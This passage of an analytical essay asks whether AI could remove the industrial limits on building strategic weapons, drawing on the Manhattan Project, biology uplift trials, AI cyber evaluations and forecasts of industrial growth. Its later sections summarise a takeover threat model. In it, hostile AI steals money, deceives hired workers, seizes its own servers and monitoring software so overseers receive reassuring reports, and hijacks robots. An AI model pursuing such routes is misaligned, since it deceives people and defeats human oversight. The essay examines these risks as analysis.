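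| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists gave the least accurate answers, although they knew the work best. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how much they had to learn, as one would expect if much of the skill is tacit. But the group was small, and its answers varied a lot.

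One result counts against the tacit-knowledge argument and suggests that some hands-on skills can be learned from video. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because beginners usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

However, the trial left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers difficult. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry one result through to the next stage. Nobody had to work in secret or manage a team, either.

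### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that the models had given a good deal of bad advice, so poor manual skill was probably not the only reason for the low success rate. They looked closely at one core task, in which participants had to plan the work on a computer before doing anything by hand.

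Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several things at once and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the lab work was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

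If a better model had given all 60 the right plan, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well were presumably more capable to begin with. Even so, more than half would still have failed at the bench, and this was only one of the three core tasks. But the estimate doesn't include any help a better model might give with the bench work.

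Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find larger gains. The team is from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a policy research institute. Their conclusion is in line with an earlier piece in SecureBio's newsletter on "the myth of the tacit knowledge barrier", but the counts from the notebooks are still hard to dismiss.

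No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been made public by early November 2026. The closest evidence, which is much weaker, is a small trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices in that trial only wrote plans, using either the company's new Beam model or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help, but it acknowledges that the sample was small and one result was a significant outlier, so the trial supports no firm conclusion in either direction. Reflection's own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

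AI seems to help most with purely digital work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological problems as novices with only the internet. That ratio is well above the top of the interval from the laboratory trial, though the two are not strictly comparable because one measures accuracy on written problems and the other measures success at a bench.

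The forecasters expect this gap to close slowly. After seeing the trial's results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those numbers look low if the models really have stopped making the planning mistakes. Parry and colleagues note that AI has been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

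The same survey roughly indicates how much laboratory skill affects the overall danger. The median forecaster put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at 0.3%. When forecasters were asked to imagine a trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median estimate rose to only 0.7%. They apparently think few people want to cause such an outbreak, or that other obstacles would stop most of those who do.

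### AI and cyberattacks

Cyber weapons need even less industry. A cyber weapon is information, so a second copy costs almost nothing, and it runs on computers that other people have already bought. Nearly all the cost comes from finding weaknesses, writing the program and learning about the target. More cognitive labor could therefore produce more weapons without anyone having to build a factory first.

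There is already some evidence that AI can do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

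AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had also completed it three times, and with so few attempts the improvement could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, that the earlier one had failed to complete. On shorter tasks, AISI had estimated in February that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both newer models then exceeded that trend.

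The simulated networks were small and easy to attack. AISI gave the models initial access, did not penalize them for setting off alarms, and had no defenders watching. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, partly fills that gap. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, names Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software.

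This is OpenAI's own judgment, and an AI company may benefit from making its product sound powerful. But the designation also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities, which makes the claim more believable. Breaking into protected software is still a narrower task than defeating an organization whose staff notice the attack and respond. Other OpenAI agents broke into a real company's systems during a test that went wrong, so the danger extends beyond simulations, though coercing a state would take far more than a break-in at one company.

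### Stuxnet and the question of strategic effect

Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, is the best-documented case of a cyberattack destroying equipment. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially taken responsibility.

The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers spent about six months writing the program, not counting testers and managers. That is two and a half to five person-years, about the same as the three person-years the Livermore physicists spent designing a bomb on paper.

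The rest of the operation needed the resources of a state. The attackers had to know the layout of the plant at Natanz in detail and get the program into a network with no internet connection. According to *The New York Times*, they also tested it on centrifuges of the type Iran used, including some that Libya had surrendered and the United States had stored in Tennessee. Even better programmers would have needed all this, because details of a particular plant have to come from spies or stolen documents, and working out how a machine will break requires either a very good model of it or a real one to test.

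Stuxnet did limited damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, somewhat more than a tenth of those installed. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising. Defenders of the operation say it gave sanctions more time to work and may have put off an Israeli air strike. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's program range from a few months to about two years. But Iran did not give up enrichment, and the two countries usually credited with Stuxnet bombed its plants in 2025, which suggests that cyber sabotage had not been enough.

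Other well-known attacks had less effect on their targets' policies. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, did damage that an American government estimate put at about $10 billion. It was aimed at Ukraine but had the same defect as a contagious disease, and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Ukraine made no concessions after either attack.

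No publicly known cyberattack has decided a war or coerced a state by itself. One reason is that victims can usually repair their systems. Once an attacker uses a flaw, defenders can also find and close it, whereas bombs of the same design still work after one has been used. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, though they then have to get every user to install the repair.

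This record is weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because governments may be saving their best tools for a major war and every well-known attack was the work of a limited number of skilled people. An attack meant to coerce a country would probably have to disable many systems at once and keep disabling them as engineers restored them. Until now, that would have taken far more experts than any government could assign to it. Enough capable AI systems could remove that shortage, but the attackers would still need detailed knowledge of each target and, to cause physical damage, somewhere to test their attacks.

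## Advanced AI: whether more thinking removes the need for factories

A shortage of skilled people has limited cyber weapons so far, and capable AI could end that shortage. The atomic bomb depended much more on factories, so it is less clear how much a huge supply of cheap thinking would have helped the Manhattan Project. A first answer comes from the project's accounts.

### What free science would have saved

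Suppose AI systems had done all of the project's scientific work for free, with the same results. Los Alamos and the research and development line together took 7.6% of the money, so the bill would have fallen from $1,890 million to $1,746 million, a factor of 1.08. In general, if science makes up a share s of a project's cost, making it free reduces the total by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s).

More capable AI would not improve on this. If it made science k times cheaper instead of free, the project would cost (1 − s) + s ÷ k of the original amount, which never falls below 1 − s. Computer engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law and use it to show why speeding up one part of a program helps little when the rest takes most of the running time.

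The table applies the formula to different ways of counting science, and to the two hypothetical projects in which planners built only Hanford or only centrifuges. Amounts are in millions of dollars and cover the period to the end of 1945.

| Project and lines counted as science | Science | Total | Science share | Cost factor if science is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual project, Los Alamos only | 74 | 1,890 | 3.9% | 1.04 |
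| Actual project, with research and development | 144 | 1,890 | 7.6% | 1.08 |
| Actual project, with Clinton Laboratories too | 171 | 1,890 | 9.0% | 1.10 |
| Plutonium only, all three lines | 171 | 701 | 24% | 1.32 |
| Centrifuges only, without Clinton Laboratories | 144 | 480 | 30% | 1.43 |

Spending on the factories may also have included some design, planning and management. If this work took a tenth of all production spending, a generous assumption, and AI did it and the government's administration for free as well, the total saving on the actual project would be 20%, cutting its cost by a factor of 1.25. By Groves's own figures, research and engineering made up only 5% of the cost of Y-12.

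### The same calculation for time

Time needs a separate calculation, because a problem that costs little to solve can hold up an expensive plant for months, as xenon did at Hanford. Groves took command in September 1942, and the first bomb test came 34 months later. For the plutonium route, the table splits those months according to what the project was mainly waiting for. The last column gives a rough upper limit on how much time perfect knowledge in September 1942 could have saved.

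| Period | Months | Main reason for the wait | Most that perfect knowledge could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 1942 to mid-March 1943 | 6 | Proof of a chain reaction, choice of company and site | 6 |
| Mid-March to late August 1943 | 5½ | Construction camp, site preparation, reactor design | 0 |
| Late August 1943 to late September 1944 | 13 | Building the B Reactor | 0 |
| Late September 1944 to early February 1945 | 4½ | Xenon, then the rise to full power | 4½ |
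| Early February to mid-July 1945 | 5 | Plutonium deliveries, last work on implosion | 0 to 5 |
| **Total** | **34** | | **10½ to 15½** |

With perfect knowledge, the project would still have taken between 18½ and 23½ months, making it 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. The 1.4 figure is more realistic, because nobody could test a plutonium bomb until Hanford had made enough plutonium. The estimates of zero months saved are also judgments. DuPont was still designing the reactors while crews built the camp, but the builders would have needed the camp anyway. The trouble with the aluminum cans ended just as the reactor was ready, so it probably caused no delay.

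The result is similar for the uranium route. If better research had produced K-25's barrier a year sooner, and the building and pumps had kept up, the 34 months would have shrunk to 22, making the work about 1.5 times as fast. Some of the missing ideas were simple. Feeding Y-12 slightly enriched uranium, for example, required no discovery made after 1942. If spying saved the Soviet program one to two years, it made the program 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast.

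However, the starting date matters a great deal. Another 45 months passed between the discovery of fission in December 1938 and September 1942. Governments built almost nothing in that time, mostly because physicists were still working out what was possible or officials did not yet believe them. Counting from the discovery, perfect knowledge would have cut the time needed from 79 months to about 23½, a factor of more than three. A government with very capable AI could hope to skip much of that early period, but it would still face roughly two years of building.

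### Finding a smaller factory

Both calculations assume that the factories stay the same, but better thinking can also change them. The gas centrifuge is the clearest case. On Kemp's figures, a centrifuge-only project would have cost about a quarter as much as the real one. Using AI to find a working centrifuge could therefore have saved about 75%, compared with 8% for using it only to replace the physicists. If the science had also been free, the centrifuge project would have cost about $336 million, less than a fifth of the actual cost.

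Large numbers of AI researchers seem well suited to this kind of search. The Manhattan Project gave up on the centrifuge even though solutions to its engineering problems already existed. With thousands of capable AI researchers, the planners could have kept a team working on every method they abandoned. They might also have learned sooner which plants they didn't need.

But one success in enrichment does not mean that every factory has a small replacement. Plutonium still comes from reactors, eight decades after Hanford. A better process also has to become a working plant, which Union Carbide expected to take years even in a highly industrialized country.

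### Using factories that other people built

A weapons program can also use existing industry. For the Manhattan Project, Chrysler converted a car plant, the Treasury lent silver and the TVA supplied electricity. The project's accounts include what it paid for such help, but not what it would have cost to create a car industry or a power system from nothing.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that the American government would take over AI research as it had taken over atomic research. The essay accepts his forecasts of AI progress but compares AI with electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. According to the essay, most weapons are made like the B-2 bomber, whose makers can buy many of their inputs from open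 industries and keep only the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversaw so much of the supply chain.

The essay is about who will control AI, so it is only indirect evidence about AI's limits. If AI is "intelligence on tap", someone still has to combine it with materials, tools and infrastructure to make a weapon, which supports the case for an industrial limit. But that limit is weaker wherever the other inputs are already for sale. The Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to such cases, since nobody sold enriched uranium or plutonium in 1942.

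Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has described in more detail than most how AI could get hold of existing industry. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that hostile AI systems with great intellectual ability but few possessions would start with actions that require knowledge and little equipment. They could steal money online, as North Korea does, and hire people to do physical work under false pretenses. They could also bargain with political factions, which Shulman expects they would do at least as well as effective human politicians.

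He concedes that nobody could build a nation's armed forces by stealing tens of billions of dollars. But the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, and a plutonium-only version would have cost about $11 billion. A thief would have more difficulty recruiting workers and keeping purchases secret. The project relied on government priority as well as wages to get its workers, and foreign purchases exposed several of A. Q. Khan's customers. Patel also objected that somebody has to open a bank account in person.

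AI systems that hijacked equipment would not need to pay for it. Shulman thinks the critical step is AI systems taking over the servers they run on, including the software that trains and monitors them. People might then keep building data centers and robots, and reading reassuring reports, without knowing they had lost control. According to a RAND paper on robotics, a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI, though existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The main danger it describes is the combination of human-level AI with robots that move well, handle objects skillfully and carry their own computers, and few of the robots in factories today fit that description.

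Another RAND study makes the best argument that control over physical systems is a serious obstacle. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team of three looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They found that disease or the mass production of very strong greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but that either would be immensely hard to achieve.

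Vermeer says a hostile AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the key weapons or factories, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept itself running after society collapsed. The amount of greenhouse gas in the team's scenario is smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic, so industry on that scale exists, but the AI would have to take control of it and evade international monitoring.

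Extinction is a much stricter test than winning a war. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but hardly any government would survive it. His list of requirements is also for an AI acting alone. A government using AI against a rival already has factories, employees and soldiers, and it does not need its machines to outlast its population. So although the study is good evidence that killing everyone would be hard, it is weak evidence that AI could not help a state build a strategic weapon.

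### Robots that build new industry

If the necessary industry does not exist, AI might direct robots to build it. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI capable of all cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery would be relatively easy to build. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how much steel, power and machinery it takes to produce more of them, and hence how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It estimates that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now.

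Other forecasts are much faster or slower. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says that an estimate of a machine economy copying itself every few months may be conservative, because some complex living things copy themselves in days. Davidson and MacAskill, of the research organization Forethought, discuss the case for doubling every week in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year.

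The table shows how long an industry would need to grow tenfold or a hundredfold at each rate. The figures of 30 years, 30% and three months are illustrative values for less precise statements.

| Output doubles every | Basis | Tenfold growth | Hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Roughly the present economy | 100 years | 200 years |
| 2.6 years | Aschenbrenner, taken as 30% a year | 9 years | 18 years |
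| 1 year | AI Frontiers | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | Shulman, "every few months" | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | Davidson and MacAskill | 3.3 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

These writers all expect rapid industrial growth, but their doubling times differ by a factor of more than 100. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a country with a tenth of America's output would take nine years to reach America's present size, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. If output doubled every week, it would take less than a month.

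Repeating the Manhattan Project would take far less than a hundredfold expansion. Hanford's builders worked about 126 million hours. A robot that did as much per hour as a builder and never stopped would work 8,760 hours a year, so about 14,400 robots could do all that labor in one year, or twice as many if each spent half its time charging or under repair. An ordinary factory could presumably make that many. The robots would not leave for other jobs or need the camp and village that accounted for nearly a quarter of Hanford's construction spending. They would still need graphite, uranium and concrete, and would have to assemble some parts in sequence.

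The weakest point in these forecasts is that such robots do not exist yet, and no factory copies itself without human workers. Welding at Hanford was too hard for most applicants, even though human hands are far better than any robot's. Amdahl's law applies here too. If people still have to do 5% of the work at their old speed, the same number of people can support at most 20 times the output, however fast robots do the rest. Rapid doubling can continue only if robots take over that 5%.

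Davidson and MacAskill partly address this by dividing the growth into stages. At first AI directs human workers, so robots need not be ready. Next come machines that can reproduce themselves, and then manufacturing that places individual atoms. The first stage is the easiest to believe, since unskilled workers made parts for Britain's centrifuges. However, the 2025 biology trial did not show that AI can direct novices well.

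Rich countries take years to approve a power plant or a block of flats, but Shulman replies that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and that a country could make enormous profits by allowing automated industry. Other countries would then feel pressure to follow, especially if they feared falling behind militarily. He says growth on Earth eventually stops because the planet cannot get rid of the waste heat, but that limit is far beyond anything needed for a weapon.

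### Institutions and experiments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the best-known defenders of the view that AI faces lasting limits, though the limits they describe are mostly legal and organizational. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI changes the world when people deploy it, and that many obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI system, so an AI that improves its own design does not remove them. They distinguish between building models, building products, users learning to use them, and organizations and laws adapting, each of which can happen only so fast. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

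This argument is persuasive about peacetime economies, and some of the history of the bomb supports it. The American and Soviet governments both had evidence that a bomb was feasible for months or years before they acted on it. But once the American government committed to the project, it moved residents off their land, took workers from other war programs and skipped the pilot plants for enrichment. It removed most of the institutional obstacles within months, while construction took years. A government that feared losing a war would probably set such obstacles aside again.

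Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the limits are permanent, and they decline to predict what would come after a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They also say that limits on AI's power *should* lie outside the AI, so their argument is partly about what governments ought to do. A government that ignored this advice would weaken the limits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take nearly the opposite view. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would defeat them, probably by means nobody could describe in advance. Patel put a version of this argument to Shulman, saying that chess players can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves will beat them. Shulman replied that people can still name the general methods by which strong players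 win, and that if an AI takeover is likely, it should not be hard to sketch some ways it could happen.

The chess comparison also leaves out experiments. A chess program is given all the rules and can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but the Manhattan Project had to discover many of nature's rules by measurement. More reasoning from Bothe's wrong figure for graphite would have led to the same mistake, and theory alone could not produce K-25's barrier. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right about weapons, an AI would have to need far fewer experiments than people do, or run them very quickly.

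An advanced AI could probably manage with fewer experiments. Heisenberg could have calculated how much uranium a bomb needed years before he did, and Seaborg predicted the trouble with plutonium-240 before anyone had measured it. Shulman mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without new experiments. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, so it is an example of using old experiments better.

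Most of the project's experiments cost little compared with its plants, but confirming the plutonium-240 and xenon problems required working reactors. An AI that knew the theory perfectly might have expected both problems, but it would still have needed a large reactor to be sure.

Shulman's case for industrial growth relies much less on thinking without experiments than Yudkowsky's does. He says the weather will stay hard to predict, but an economy can build another million factories without better forecasts. He assumes only that AI can match the best people and that it and the machines it runs can then be copied in great numbers, and whether he is right depends mainly on the robots.

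### The plants behind AI's thinking

AI itself needs a great deal of industry, although the calculation at the start assumed that it was free. After their first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of that is for purposes other than AI, or for buildings outside the United States. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo program's about $244 billion. The four companies' planned spending is about six times the Manhattan Project figure and three times the Apollo figure.

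The largest AI data center also needs more power than the wartime plants did. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research institute Epoch AI lists its capacity as about 946 megawatts, three times the most that Oak Ridge could draw.

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, asked how large a single training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent as freely as it did on Apollo. They estimated that the run could use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, and about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, which is more than New York City's average power use and 24 times Oak Ridge's maximum.

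Generating that much power would cost about $8 billion by Berg and Ho's estimate, a small part of the budget, but power stations larger than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. They expect the government could avoid this delay by concentrating gas plants that companies already plan to build, and by using its legal powers to give the project priority, much as the Manhattan Project did. They also warn that large training runs depend on a series of smaller experiments that take time whatever the budget.

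Building data centers only to design a bomb would cost far more than it saved. Saving 8% of a $30 billion project is worth $2.4 billion, about a third of one percent of the companies' planned spending for one year. But for AI, at least, companies are building the industrial base before anyone needs it for a weapon, and customers are already paying for it, so a government could rent or take over part of an existing data center.

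People often compare computing power with enriched uranium, because both come from large, expensive plants that few countries can build alone. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, and Shulman notes that giant data centers are few and easy to identify. A government that wants to slow a rival can therefore restrict chip sales, much as exporters restrict centrifuge parts. The United States does this with China.

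The comparison is weaker for what the plants produce. An enrichment plant makes one product, enriched uranium, which is destroyed when it is used in a bomb, while a data center can work on drugs one month and on a weapon the next. The models it trains are also easy to copy, so a thief who steals one can run it on as many chips as he can find, whereas a thief who steals uranium has only what he can carry.

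A data center can also be used to develop better software, which can help reduce the need for data centers. Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that a better chip design improves only the chips made afterward, while better software can improve every chip already in use. Oak Ridge made a similar one-time gain when Groves ran his plants in series, but K-25 could not be used to help design the centrifuge that replaced it.

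Shulman cited a 2023 estimate that better software was halving the computation needed for a given result in less than a year. At that pace, the computation needed falls tenfold in at most a little over three years, which is about as much as the centrifuge cut the cost of each bomb's uranium. He also pointed to a period in which computing per dollar improved a millionfold while research effort grew only 18-fold, or about 20 doublings of output for a little over four doublings of input. If AI did the research, each round of improvement would supply more than enough extra researchers for the next.

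Shulman adds that progress will slow if the work also needs something AI cannot supply. Chips are still made in factories that take years to build and depend on machines that very few companies make. Software can get more out of existing chips, but nobody knows how much more.

For the same reasons, limits on computing power would be harder to enforce than limits on enrichment. An inspector who knows how many centrifuges a country has, and what uranium goes into them, can estimate how many bombs' worth of enriched uranium it could make in a year. Counting chips doesn't allow a similar estimate, because what the chips can do depends on their software and can change without anyone building anything.
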